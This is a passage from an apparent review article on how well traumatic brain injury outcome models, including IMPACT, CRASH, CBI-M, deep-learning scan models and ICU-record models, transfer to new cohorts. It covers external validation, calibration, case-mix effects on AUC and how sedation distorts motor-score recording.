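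Pease, Arefan and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest test of transfer in *Outcome Prediction in Patients with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Using Deep Learning*. They trained one model on admission scans and another on clinical data, then combined the two in a "fusion" model. On their own data, the fusion model predicted unfavourable outcome better than IMPACT did, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.82. They then tested the models on an external group of TRACK-TBI patients, which included 220 patients from 18 institutions according to *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways*, a review of such systems.

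The ranking reversed on the new patients, with IMPACT reaching an AUC of 0.83 for unfavourable outcome, the imaging model 0.73 and the fusion model 0.68. The fusion model had previously led IMPACT by 0.06 but now trailed it by 0.15. For death, Pease and colleagues found no significant difference between IMPACT and any of their models. This does not establish that the models were equally good, because there were only 220 patients and the confidence interval for IMPACT alone ran from 0.77 to 0.90.

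Pease and colleagues also report that the fusion model outperformed neurosurgeons' predictions. This is encouraging for computer aids in general, but the 2008 regression would have been the better choice for a hospital, at least for predicting disability. Shandong Wu, one of the senior researchers, said in the Radiological Society of North America's *Deep Learning Model Analyzes Head CT to Predict sTBI Patient Outcomes*, "We learned to be cautious about the use of AI in prognosis." Wu wants more tests on external data before anyone treats the model as generalisable.

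A later scan model by Hibi and colleagues (2024) did better. It used a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into blocks and learns how they relate to each other. In external validation, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a model that used clinical variables. This is evidence that information in the scan can remain useful on new patients. It does not show that the network extracts more from the scan than a radiologist's standard readings would, because the clinical model did not include those readings. The reported confidence interval, 0.857 to 0.862, is again implausibly narrow. An interval that accounted for chance in the selection of patients would be this narrow only with tens of thousands of patients.

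Both studies appear in *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a systematic review by Romeo, Baxevanidis and colleagues (2026). The review covers 22 studies of AI applied to CT scans in TBI, ten of which tried to predict patients' outcomes. Those ten included between 29 and 2,806 patients each, and all used existing hospital records. Romeo and colleagues judged all ten to be at high risk of bias. Every one had weaknesses in its analysis, such as poor handling of missing data, likely overfitting, inadequate validation or incomplete reporting of performance. Eight also had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

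The high risk of bias leaves little basis for choosing a scan model over IMPACT, though it does not mean that the results are wrong. The rating covers both the unfavourable external result of Pease and colleagues and the favourable one of Hibi and colleagues. The studies also predicted different outcomes, from death to the need for surgery, and their methods varied so much that Romeo and colleagues did not pool the results.

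Scan findings with standard names may transfer more easily than features learned by a neural network. *Pathological Computed Tomography Features Associated With Adverse Outcomes* grouped the findings that appear together on scans of people with mild TBI. The researchers first analyzed 1,935 TRACK-TBI patients, then repeated the analysis in 2,594 patients from the European CENTER-TBI cohort, who were on average ten years older and more often had visible damage. The groups were nearly identical, and bleeding on the brain's surface without other injuries was the most common pattern in both cohorts. Because the researchers repeated the grouping on the European data, the result shows that the patterns recur, which is weaker evidence than a fixed model predicting risks correctly.

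### A severity scale that includes blood markers

Damaged brain cells release proteins into the blood. One of the most studied is GFAP (glial fibrillary acidic protein), which comes from the cells that support neurons. A blood test could help where the coma score is least informative, such as in patients who are sedated or have "mild" injuries.

Nelson, Magnus and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond mild, moderate, and severe traumatic brain injury*, used such markers to build a continuous scale of severity. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Here, the "answers" are 24 signs of injury: six clinical signs, 13 scan findings and five blood markers. For a sign that is either present or absent, the model is:

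chance that the sign is present = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the patient's severity, measured in standard deviations from the average patient. The threshold b is the severity at which the sign has a 50% chance of being present, and a is how sharply that chance rises around the threshold. A small brainstem bleed called a Duret haemorrhage has a threshold of about 3.1, so it marks only the most extreme injuries. Contusions and subdural bleeding have thresholds between 0.4 and 1. Epidural haematomas say little about severity, which fits the IMPACT finding that patients with one tend to do relatively well. GFAP was the most informative of the blood markers and helped to distinguish patients across the whole range, including those with minor injuries.

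The scale handles missing information well because, once a and b are known for every sign, a computer can find the θ that best fits whichever signs a hospital has recorded. Nelson and colleagues estimated a and b in 2,545 TRACK-TBI patients and kept them fixed when they scored 4,500 CENTER-TBI patients, for whom only 17 of the 24 signs were usable. The two studies had measured GFAP with different tests, so the same value would have indicated different amounts of damage in the two cohorts. The team therefore converted the European values using a table made by running American samples on both tests.

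Nelson and colleagues tested whether the scores helped to predict outcome by adding them to the IMPACT scores in a regression. They measured the benefit with a pseudo-R², which runs from 0 to 1 and roughly indicates how much of the variation in outcome a model explains. Across the two cohorts and three outcomes (death, unfavourable outcome and incomplete recovery), the severity score raised the pseudo-R² by 0.03 to 0.16 over the IMPACT core model and by 0.01 to 0.07 over the extended model. The gain over the extended model is modest, as expected, because that model already includes scan findings.

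These results support using the scale in both cohorts, but they do not show that predictions based on it transfer. Nelson and colleagues fitted separate regressions of outcome on severity in each cohort, so they did not test whether a given score means the same risk of death in Europe as in America. Severity alone was clearly more strongly linked to incomplete recovery in CENTER-TBI (pseudo-R² of 0.24) than in TRACK-TBI (0.08). Part of this gap could come from the wider range of injuries in the European cohort.

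The benefit also does not depend mainly on the blood markers. When Nelson and colleagues recalculated the American scores without them, the new scores correlated at 0.97 with the old ones, and the pseudo-R² fell by only about 0.03 on average. Hospitals took many of the samples 12 hours or more after the injury, when some markers had already peaked, so earlier sampling might have shown a larger benefit from the markers.

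### CBI-M in Europe and the United States

The CBI-M framework uses a broader set of first-day information, grouped into four pillars: clinical, biomarker, imaging and modifier. In the test by Pisică and colleagues, the clinical pillar consisted of the coma score and pupils, and the biomarker pillar of three blood proteins. The modifier pillar included age, medical history, the cause of the injury and complications such as low blood pressure. The team added one pillar at a time and measured how well the model ranked patients by their outcome at six months.

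| Pillars in the model | Death, CENTER-TBI | Death, TRACK-TBI | Unfavourable outcome, CENTER-TBI | Unfavourable outcome, TRACK-TBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Clinical, biomarker | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Clinical, biomarker, imaging | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These AUCs are higher than those of the IMPACT models in the same cohorts, but most of the patients here had mild injuries and few died, which makes ranking easier. The order of the steps also favours the blood markers, because they are added before the scan findings, with which they overlap heavily, and before age, one of the strongest predictors in the IMPACT models. The rise from 0.83 to 0.88 is an improvement on a model that does not include age.

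Pisică and colleagues made a fairer comparison in patients who met the IMPACT entry criteria. For death, the full CBI-M model had a pseudo-R² of 0.57 in the European CENTER-TBI cohort, against 0.36 for the IMPACT laboratory model. In the American TRACK-TBI cohort, the figures were 0.62 and 0.47, with overlapping confidence intervals. For unfavourable outcome, they were 0.49 and 0.29 in CENTER-TBI, and 0.55 and 0.44 in TRACK-TBI. First-day data seem to contain substantial prognostic information that the IMPACT predictors miss, though this is clearer in the European cohort.

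The similar results in the two cohorts show that the same kinds of information are useful on both continents, but not that a CBI-M model transfers. Pisică and colleagues chose the curves and interactions and fitted the weights separately in each cohort, so a formula with European weights could still give American patients the wrong risks. They also refitted the IMPACT and CRASH models, which makes the comparison fair but removes the errors in predicted risk that appeared when other teams applied the 2008 equations unchanged.

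Scans showed a skull fracture in 37% of CENTER-TBI patients but in fewer than 2% of TRACK-TBI patients. Pisică and colleagues attribute this partly to three-dimensional images of the bone, which European centres used and American centres did not routinely make. A weight for skull fracture learned from one cohort could therefore be badly wrong in the other. The two studies also used different tests for two of the three blood proteins. Pisică and colleagues avoided this problem by expressing each value relative to the average in its own cohort, but a doctor with a single new patient has no such average.

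The study did not assess calibration. Pisică and colleagues call this a possible limitation and explain that they wanted to explore associations, not develop a prognostic model. They call for a more compact model and thorough validation. To test transfer directly, researchers could fit such a model in one cohort, convert the blood values to a common scale as Nelson and colleagues did, and apply the unchanged formula to the other cohort.

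Even if the model transferred well, it would not be usable everywhere, because blood markers for brain injury are not yet widely available, as Pisică and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the samples in their analysis were taken more than 13 hours after the injury in Europe and nearly 16 hours after it in the United States. Decisions about surgery often cannot wait that long, but the results could still be ready for later talks with the family.

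## Whether models built on intensive-care records transfer

Intensive-care staff keep collecting data long after the first day, including pressure readings every minute, repeated blood tests, and records of drugs and procedures. A dynamic model uses these data to update its forecast during the stay. This could correct a wrong early forecast, but the records also depend on each hospital's practices, including when and how often staff take measurements. In tests on new patients, models based on pressure readings have kept most of their ability to rank patients by risk. Two models built on the general records of one Boston hospital lost much more of that ability when researchers applied them to other American hospitals.

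### A forecast from pressure readings

An injured brain can swell or bleed, which raises the pressure inside the skull (intracranial pressure). If that pressure gets too close to the blood pressure, too little blood reaches the brain. Doctors therefore track the difference between the two, called the cerebral perfusion pressure:

perfusion pressure = mean arterial blood pressure − intracranial pressure

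A blood pressure of 85 mmHg and an intracranial pressure of 15 give a perfusion pressure of 70. Treatment usually aims to keep perfusion pressure between 60 and 70 and intracranial pressure below about 20.

In 2019, a Finnish team built a model from these three pressures and the patient's age, using 472 patients from three university hospitals. All of them had a pressure probe in the skull for at least 24 hours, and 92 (19%) died within 30 days. The model is a logistic regression, like the IMPACT models, but apart from age its predictors are summaries of the readings, such as the average intracranial pressure over the last eight hours and how steeply its highest values are rising. The model gives its first forecast after 24 hours and updates it every eight hours until 120 hours, recalculating the summaries from new readings but keeping the weights fixed. For patients who died in the first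 five days, the team left out the last 12 hours of readings so that the model would not simply detect that doctors had stopped treatment.

In cross-validation, the AUC rose from 0.67 on the first day to 0.81 on the fifth. In a second version, which also used the eye and motor scores, it rose from 0.72 to 0.84. A regression that the team refitted with the predictors of the IMPACT laboratory model had an AUC of 0.78 in the same patients. One day of pressure readings was thus less informative than the admission data, and five days were at best slightly more so.

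In 2022, the team retrained the pressure model on 686 patients from four Finnish hospitals. They tested it on 464 patients from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and 174 from the American eICU database. The retrained model kept only six of the original 15 features but performed almost identically to the original in Finland. The three pressures overlap so much that different features can carry the same information, so the choice of features reveals little about the injury.

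| | Finland (cross-validation) | Stockholm | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 686 | 464 | 174 |
| Deaths | 17% by day 30 | 13% by day 30 | 30% in hospital |
| AUC after 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUC after 120 hours | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False positives after 24 hours | 11.7% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| False positives after 120 hours | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| False negatives | 12–13% | About 7% | About 23% |

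A false positive is a patient who survived despite a predicted risk of death above 50%, and a false negative is one who died despite a lower predicted risk.

The ranking transferred fully to Stockholm, where doctors follow a similar treatment protocol, and somewhat less well to the United States. The American patients were younger but more severely injured, and may have included people with gunshot wounds, whom the Nordic cohorts excluded. With only 174 patients, the gap between 0.73 and 0.79 could also be due to chance.

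The reported false-positive rates are percentages of all patients, not of patients predicted to die, so they understate how often a prediction of death was wrong. The team writes that fewer than 3 in 100 patients survived when the model predicted death, but in Stockholm about three in ten did. The rate there was 2.4% of 464 patients, or 11 people. About 60 patients died and the model missed about 34 of them, so it predicted death for roughly 37 patients, including the 11 who survived. Five of those 11 had a favourable outcome a year later. In eICU, the model identified only about 12 of some 52 deaths.

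The team did not report a calibration intercept or slope. They describe the model as "calibrated" to avoid false positives, but they mean that they chose a 50% cutoff. The Stockholm counts still allow a rough check of the predicted risks. After 24 hours, 94 survivors and about 28 patients who later died had a predicted risk above 50%. Only about a quarter of this group died, so the early predictions were far too high for them. Of the patients above the cutoff at 120 hours, about 70% died, which is plausible for accurate predictions. These figures support the team's suggestion to restrict the model to patients monitored for at least three days.

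### A neural network that reads the whole record

The Finnish model needs only a few signals that most intensive-care units already record. Bhattacharyay and colleagues instead gave their networks nearly everything in the CENTER-TBI records of 1,550 intensive-care patients in 65 centres. Their 2022 model made a single forecast from the first 24 hours of data, and their 2023 model updated its forecast every two hours.

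Such records mix numbers, categories, free text and gaps. The team turned every entry into a token, a label that combines a variable with its value. For example, a total GCS of 4 is one token. For continuous measurements such as blood pressure, the team divided the range seen in the training patients into up to 20 bins, each with its own token. Missing values also get their own tokens, so nobody has to estimate them. In the first 24 hours, a typical patient had 532 different tokens, excluding those for missing values.

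A neural network cannot calculate with labels, so it learns a short list of numbers, or vector, for each token. This step is called embedding. The network also learns how much weight each token deserves, and combines a patient's n tokens into one vector:

x = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / n

Here v is a token's vector and w is its weight. The 2022 model converts x directly into the chance of exceeding each level of the GOSE, so a family can consider more than one probability, such as the chance of survival and the chance of living independently.

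The team compared three sets of predictors: the ten in the IMPACT extended and laboratory models, those ten plus eight more, and all 1,151 predictors. The eight added predictors were retirement, education, four blood proteins, the worst injury score for the head and neck, and memory loss after the injury.

| Predictors | AUC, survival | AUC, GOSE 5–8 | AUC, GOSE 8 | Slope, survival | Slope, GOSE 8 |
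|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1,151 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The full record helped most in predicting survival. It helped little in predicting complete recovery, for which the calibration slope was only 0.68 even in the cohort that supplied the training data. Across all levels of the GOSE, the full model ranked two patients with different outcomes correctly 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the model using only the ten predictors.

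Some of the gain came from doctors' own forecasts, which influenced the full model more than any other variable. The team left these forecasts out of the set of 18 variables because they can be self-fulfilling, since a doctor who expects a poor outcome may withdraw life support. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 144 of the 205 patients who died in intensive care.

For the 2023 model, Bhattacharyay and colleagues divided each stay into two-hour windows and computed a vector x for each. A recurrent neural network then processes the windows in order, carrying a summary h of the patient's course from one to the next:

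h(now) = f(h(two hours ago), x(now))

The network learns the function f and converts each new h into a set of GOSE probabilities. The same blood pressure can therefore lead to different forecasts, depending on what happened earlier in the stay. The model used 738 variables fixed at admission and 428 that staff collected during intensive care.

The team scored how well the forecasts ranked patients, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, and interpreted the score as the share of variation in outcome explained. By this measure, the model explained at most 52%. Data collected during intensive care added 2 percentage points at the start of the stay and 5 after a week. The 2022 model had reached 57% on the same measure with first-day data alone. This comparison gives no sign that updating the forecasts helped much, but it doesn't show that updating made them worse, because the two studies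 tuned and evaluated their networks separately.

The model also did worse for patients who stayed longer than 5.75 days, for whom updates would be most useful, explaining 11 percentage points less of the variation in their outcomes. Its calibration slope was adequate from about eight hours after admission but began to fall after the third day, so its forecasts became slightly too extreme for the patients who remained.

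All these results come from cross-validation. The team split the patients into five groups, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this 20 times with new splits. They balanced the groups by outcome but did not keep hospitals or countries apart. The centres contributed an average of about 24 patients each, so a typical test patient had around 19 others from the same hospital in the training data. The results therefore show how the model performs on further patients from the same centres and years, but not how it would perform in a country that supplied no training data. Leaving out one country at a time would have tested that better.

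Moving the model would also be difficult in practice because the 2022 design treats any token absent from the training data as "unrecognised". A hospital with other variable names, categories or languages would produce many such tokens unless someone first translated its records into the CENTER-TBI format. Even recognised tokens could mislead. For example, a missing heart rate on arrival shifted the forecast towards a better outcome, and that association may depend on how European emergency rooms keep their charts. The same group has since built a related model that predicts changes in treatment intensity.

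### Dynamic measures in the first 24 hours

A Swedish study from November 2026 also found that intensive-care measurements add little to admission data. In *Analysis of outcome predictors in traumatic brain injury patients*, Thelin, Fletcher-Sandersjöö and colleagues (2026) examined 321 variables from the first 24 hours in 1,266 patients at Karolinska. They kept 36 after removing variables that barely varied, duplicated others or had little influence on the predictions. Age and the GCS were the most important. The others included the blood protein S100B, urine output and pressure reactivity, which measures whether intracranial pressure rises and falls with blood pressure. A strong link suggests that the brain's vessels have lost control of their blood flow.

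Thelin and colleagues describe the improvement from these dynamic measures as "very minor". For favourable outcome, their regression had an AUC of 0.75 with admission data and 0.77 with all the first-day data. The gain was much larger for survival, from 0.67 to 0.79, but those figures are hard to trust. A regression with the IMPACT laboratory predictors had an AUC of only 0.58 for survival, whereas the original IMPACT models had reached 0.81 to 0.86 in other cohorts. This may be because the team calculated the AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of predicted risks, which would lower it sharply when few patients die.

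The study provides little evidence about transfer because all the patients came from one hospital and the team tested the models on a random selection of them. The paper gives the size of this test group as 20% of the patients and also as 377 people, which would be 30%. The patients also came from the same hospital and years as the Stockholm group in the Finnish study, so the two Swedish results are not independent. The main analysis reduced each signal to its median over the day, so it could not show what a patient's course over several days would add.

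### Predicting harmful pressure half an hour ahead

In *Development and external validation of a machine learning model*, Carra, Güiza and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a patient in Leuven or elsewhere would have a harmful episode of intracranial pressure 30 minutes later. This is a much shorter horizon than that of forecasts of death or disability, which have to look weeks or months ahead.

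They define harmful episodes by both intracranial pressure and duration, because earlier studies had linked both to poor recovery. An episode counts if the pressure stays above 15 mmHg for more than three hours, above 22 for more than 25 minutes, or above 30 for more than ten minutes. The input is the previous four hours of intracranial and blood pressure, recorded every minute. Nine models each estimate the chance of one type of episode, and a random forest combines their outputs into a single probability.

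Carra and colleagues developed the model on 290 European patients, most of them treated between 2003 and 2005, and tested it on 264 CENTER-TBI patients treated a decade later, after care had changed. The AUC was 0.92 in cross-validation and 0.94 in the CENTER-TBI patients. The predicted risks were also close to the observed ones, with a calibration intercept of 0.03 and a slope of 0.91 (the abstract gives 0.93). This is the best external result of any model here.

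The short horizon probably explains much of this success. Pressure that is already rising often continues to rise, and the forecast does not depend on rehabilitation, family decisions or the date of discharge. All the patients also had the same kind of probe, placed in the brain tissue.

The test was easier than bedside use would be, however. Carra and colleagues used 8,421 harmful episodes and 16,840 selected harmless ones, so a third of the test cases were harmful. The model detected 78% of the harmful episodes and correctly dismissed 94% of the harmless ones, and 87% of its alarms were right. If only one case in ten were harmful and the detection rates stayed the same, just 59% of the alarms would be right:

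(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.06) = 0.59

Some test patients may also have come from the same units as the development patients, because hospitals in Leuven and Monza both supplied development data and took part in the CENTER-TBI monitoring study. This work did not test the model on patients outside Europe, and Carra and colleagues say that only a trial could show whether acting on its alarms helps patients.

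### From one Boston hospital to the rest of the United States

Public databases let researchers validate a model externally without enrolling patients. For example, they can develop a model on MIMIC-IV, the records of one Boston hospital, and test it on eICU. Two recent models for brain-injured patients show how much accuracy can drop even within one country.

*Creation and validation of a mortality risk prediction model for ICU patients* (Wu and Li, 2025) uses data on 2,788 patients from MIMIC-IV and 816 from eICU. Its regression predicts death from seven first-day variables: age, a general illness score, mechanical ventilation, breathing rate, blood sodium, clotting time and a measure of acid in the blood. It does not use brain scan or pupil findings.

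| Death within | AUC, MIMIC-IV training set | AUC, MIMIC-IV test set | AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 14 days | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 28 days | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The MIMIC-IV test set was a random 30% of the same hospital's patients, and its AUCs were probably higher than the training set's by chance. In eICU, the AUC was lower than in the training set by 0.07 for death within seven days and by 0.14 for death within 28 days. eICU follows patients only until they leave hospital, so the analysis may have counted some later deaths as survivals, which may explain part of the larger drop at 28 days.

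Wu and Li report perfect calibration in eICU, with an intercept of 0.000 and a slope of 1.000 at all three time points. A model applied unchanged to new patients would almost never produce these exact values three times. Refitting or recalibrating the model on the eICU patients and then checking it on the same patients would produce them automatically. If that is what happened, the figures do not measure how accurate the original model's predicted risks were.

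Wu and Li also report that the new model beat the IMPACT core and CRASH basic models, which had AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.54 in eICU. Those two models had AUCs above 0.80 for death in CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI, so their near-chance results in eICU suggest a problem with the data more than with the models. Wu and Li say that missing laboratory and imaging data prevented a direct comparison with IMPACT and CRASH.

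The second model lost even more accuracy. In *Comparative machine learning to predict acute kidney injury in traumatic brain injury*, Gu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained seven algorithms on MIMIC-IV to predict sudden kidney damage, a common complication of intensive care. They then applied the algorithms without retraining to 3,067 eICU patients. The best, XGBoost, had an AUC close to 1 on its training data, 0.775 on other patients from the Boston hospital and 0.620 in eICU. The drop within the Boston hospital is a sign of overfitting, and the further drop in eICU removed more than half of the model's remaining advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5).

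Gu and colleagues nevertheless see evidence that the models transfer, because the algorithms kept a "consistent ranking" from one database to the other, but their results only partly support this.

| Algorithm | AUC, MIMIC-IV | Rank | AUC, eICU | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.775 | 1 | 0.620 | 1= |
| Neural network | 0.771 | 2 | 0.603 | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 0.771 | 3 | 0.616 | 3 |
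| Random forest | 0.768 | 4 | 0.620 | 1= |
| Logistic regression | 0.763 | 5 | 0.610 | 5 |
| LightGBM | 0.741 | 6 | 0.613 | 4 |
| Decision tree | 0.728 | 7 | 0.563 | 7 |

The neural network fell from second to sixth place, and the random forest rose from fourth to joint first. Only the single decision tree was clearly worse than the rest in eICU. The other six algorithms were within 0.017 of each other, and their confidence intervals overlapped, so their order could easily be due to chance.

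XGBoost could still be the best of the seven models if all seven were too inaccurate to use, so even an identical ranking would not show that the models transfer. With an AUC of 0.62, XGBoost would give a patient who developed kidney damage a lower predicted risk than one who did not in 38 of every 100 such pairs.

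## How differences in patients and in recording shift predictions

A model can give wrong forecasts in a new hospital because the patients there are different, because similar patients are more likely to survive there, or because staff record the same injury differently. Each of these affects the ranking of patients and their predicted risks differently, so the pattern of errors gives some clue to the cause. The IMPACT models predicted too many deaths in CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI, and the different mix of ages and injuries doesn't fully explain this. Hospitals also seem to record the motor score, one of the strongest predictors, very differently than they did in the 1980s and 1990s.

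### Changes in patients, outcomes and records

Let x stand for the facts a model uses, such as age and motor score, and y for the outcome. How often each combination of the two occurs in a cohort depends on two things:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is the case mix, or how common each combination of predictor values is. The second, p(y | x), is the risk of the outcome for patients with a given combination. A change in p(x) is a covariate shift, and a change in p(y | x) is a concept shift. A prognostic model estimates p(y | x).

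*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) considers a pure covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. A prognostic model that gives every kind of patient the right risk stays calibrated under this shift. Its AUC changes, however, because AUC depends on how the predictors are distributed among those who died and those who survived. Researchers should therefore expect a different AUC in a new setting, but look for a cause if calibration changes markedly.

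This rule assumes that the recorded predictors capture everything relevant that differs between the cohorts. Suppose a model includes age but not frailty, and that among 75-year-olds with a certain injury, 60% of frail patients die and 30% of the others. If one in five is frail, the risk for the whole group is 36%. In a cohort where three in five are frail, it is 48%, so a model that predicts 36% is wrong there even though the death rates for frail and non-frail patients are the same. An analyst without data on frailty would call this a concept shift.

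Brain injury is especially prone to this problem. Failure to move predicts death because the damage that stops patients moving also kills them, but the model includes only the outward sign. Van Amsterdam gives the example of yellow fingers, which are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. With such predictors, neither calibration nor the AUC is sure to carry over to a new setting.

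A change in recording can look like either kind of shift. Imagine that half of the patients who truly cannot move die, compared with 10% of those who would reach towards a painful stimulus. In a new hospital, 40% of the patients with the lowest motor score belong to the second group but are sedated. The death rate at that score is then

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

A model fitted where staff tested patients before sedation would predict 50%. It would also rank patients less well, because two very different groups now have the same score.

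| What differs in the new cohort | Usual effect on AUC | Usual effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Higher if risks are more spread out, lower if patients are more alike | None, if the model was right for every kind of patient |
| Overall risk for patients with the same predictors | Little | Intercept moves |
| Strength of the predictors | Higher if they are stronger | Slope moves in the same direction |
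| Less accurate recording of a predictor | Lower | Slope falls, and the intercept may move |
| Broader or narrower definition of the outcome | Often little | Intercept moves |

Several of these changes usually happen at once and can cancel each other out, so an intercept near zero does not prove that nothing has changed.

### How much of the AUC comes from the case mix

To separate case mix from the other causes, researchers calculate the case-mix-corrected AUC, which is the AUC a model would have in the new cohort if all its predicted risks were correct. Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues gave a direct formula for it, which they call the model-based concordance, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*.

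The calculation uses only the predicted risks. Take two patients with risks of death of 80% and 20%. The chance that the first dies and the second survives is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When exactly one of them dies, it is therefore the higher-risk patient 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). For patients with risks of 60% and 40%, the figure is only 69%. The formula does this for every pair of patients:

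expected AUC = (sum of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over pairs where pᵢ > pⱼ) / (sum of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all pairs)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted risks of two patients, the lower sum counts each pair in both orders, and ties count as half. The formula does not use the outcomes, so only case mix can make the expected AUC differ from the original one. If the observed AUC differs from the expected one by more than chance would explain, the predictors work better or worse than they did originally.

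Yue and colleagues report all three figures for TRACK-TBI.

| Model and outcome | AUC, original patients | AUC expected from the TRACK-TBI case mix | AUC observed in TRACK-TBI | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT laboratory, death | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| IMPACT laboratory, unfavourable outcome | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| CRASH CT, death | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| CRASH CT, unfavourable outcome | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.20 |

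For deaths, the IMPACT laboratory model's AUC was 0.05 higher in the American patients than in its original ones. The expected AUC did not rise, so the new patients were no easier to tell apart. The predictors must have had stronger effects, which the slope of 1.37 also suggests. The confidence intervals of the expected and observed AUCs overlap (0.77 to 0.82 and 0.79 to 0.88), but the interval for the slope, 1.05 to 1.69, excludes 1. Dijkland and colleagues found the same pattern in CENTER-TBI, where the AUC for death rose to 0.85 but the case-mix-corrected AUC did not.

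The CRASH model's predictions of death improved for a different reason, which is that outcomes in this group were easier to predict. Patients with a GCS of 13 or 14, few of whom die, made up 47% of the group, compared with 30% of the original CRASH patients. The expected AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which accounts for most of the increase in the model's AUC, and the slope was close to 1.

The reason the IMPACT predictors became stronger is less clear. Better measurement may have contributed, since a single neuroradiologist who did not know the clinical details read all the TRACK-TBI scans. But the IMPACT core model, which uses no scan findings, also had a higher AUC for death than expected (0.81 against 0.77). Survival may also have improved most for patients whose chances were already good, which would widen the gap between low-risk and high-risk patients.

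The same method can show a loss of discrimination. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) fitted a model with the three IMPACT core predictors to 1,716 CRASH trial patients from 19 European centres and applied it to 3,135 patients from 36 centres outside Europe. The expected AUC was 0.85 in Europe and 0.83 outside it. When the team corrected the predicted risks to match the outcomes in the new centres, the expected AUC outside Europe fell to 0.78. Case mix accounts for 0.02 of the total drop of 0.07, and the changed risks for 0.05.

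The model also predicted far too few deaths outside Europe, with an intercept of 1.44. Yet the intercepts varied as much among the European centres (a standard deviation of 0.82) as among those elsewhere (0.81). Outside Europe, the model therefore had a large average error in addition to the kind of variation between hospitals already present within Europe.

A newer approach weights the patients in a validation study so that, as a group, they resemble the population in which a hospital wants to use the model. In simulations, *Propensity based standardization to enhance the validation* (2023) found that this gave an unbiased AUC only when the weighting method was flexible and the study included every kind of patient found in the target population. A cohort of young adults, for example, could not be weighted to represent 80-year-olds.

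### Many more patients with no motor response

The original IMPACT patients and the CENTER-TBI patients who met the same entry criteria differ most in age and motor score.

| | IMPACT development cohort | CENTER-TBI |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 30 | 49 |
| No motor response (score 1) | 16% | 45% |
| Motor score 2 to 4 | 48% | 21% |
| Motor score 5 or 6 | 30% | 34% |
| Motor score untestable or missing | 5% | 0% |
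| Neither pupil reacts (where recorded) | 25% | 19% |
| Marshall class V or VI (where recorded) | 37% | 38% |
| Dead at six months | 28% | 30% |
| Unfavourable outcome at six months | 48% | 55% |

Dijkland and colleagues conclude that the CENTER-TBI patients had more severe injuries. The motor scores suggest this, but most of the other figures do not. Unreactive pupils were less common than in the IMPACT cohort, and large masses of blood or bruised tissue were about equally common. Mortality was barely higher, even though the patients were much older. Bleeding over the brain's surface was more common (65% against 39%), but it no longer predicted a significantly worse outcome.

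Scores of 2 to 4 became less than half as common and scores of 1 nearly three times as common, but the best scores also became slightly more common, which would be odd if injuries had become worse in general. Sedation and drugs that paralyse the muscles would have this effect, because doctors often give them when they insert a breathing tube, and the patients who need a tube are mostly those who would otherwise score in the lower or middle range.

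TRACK-TBI has the same excess. Of the patients who met the IMPACT criteria and had a motor score, 191 (44%) had no motor response, and 50 of those 191 died (26%). Among the 26 patients with a score of 2, who should have been slightly better off, eight died (31%). The second group is very small, but the CRASH trial had a similar reversal at the bottom of the full coma scale. Some patients with the lowest score were probably less badly injured than the score implies.

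Predictions depend heavily on which score a study uses. Gravesteijn and colleagues used the last score recorded in the emergency department, after doctors had stabilised the patient, when many patients would already have had a breathing tube. They used an earlier score only if that one was missing. Dijkland and colleagues derived scores using the IMPACT database's method and estimated any that were still missing. In both papers, 45% of patients had no motor response.

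Staff can also mark a score as untestable, and the IMPACT data have a separate category for this. No CENTER-TBI patient in Dijkland and colleagues' analysis was in that category. Nelson and colleagues report that 39 of the 2,545 patients in the whole TRACK-TBI cohort had an untestable motor score, while 187 had an untestable verbal score. Some difference is expected because a breathing tube prevents speech but not movement. But a heavily sedated patient cannot show a true motor response either, and hospitals may often have entered a 1 instead of marking the score untestable.

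Nelson and colleagues treated untestable scores as missing. When they made them a separate category instead, the estimates were unstable and did not indicate that these patients had more severe injuries. This supports keeping "untestable" separate from "no response". The evidence is weak, though, because few patients had a motor score coded as untestable, and patients with missing verbal scores tended to have worse injuries by other signs.

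How staff code an examination finding can change an individual patient's predicted risk more than any correction for country or decade. The IMPACT core model predicts a 9% risk of death for a 35-year-old who reaches towards pain and has two reacting pupils. If staff sedate this patient and then record no movement, the predicted risk rises to more than 24%.

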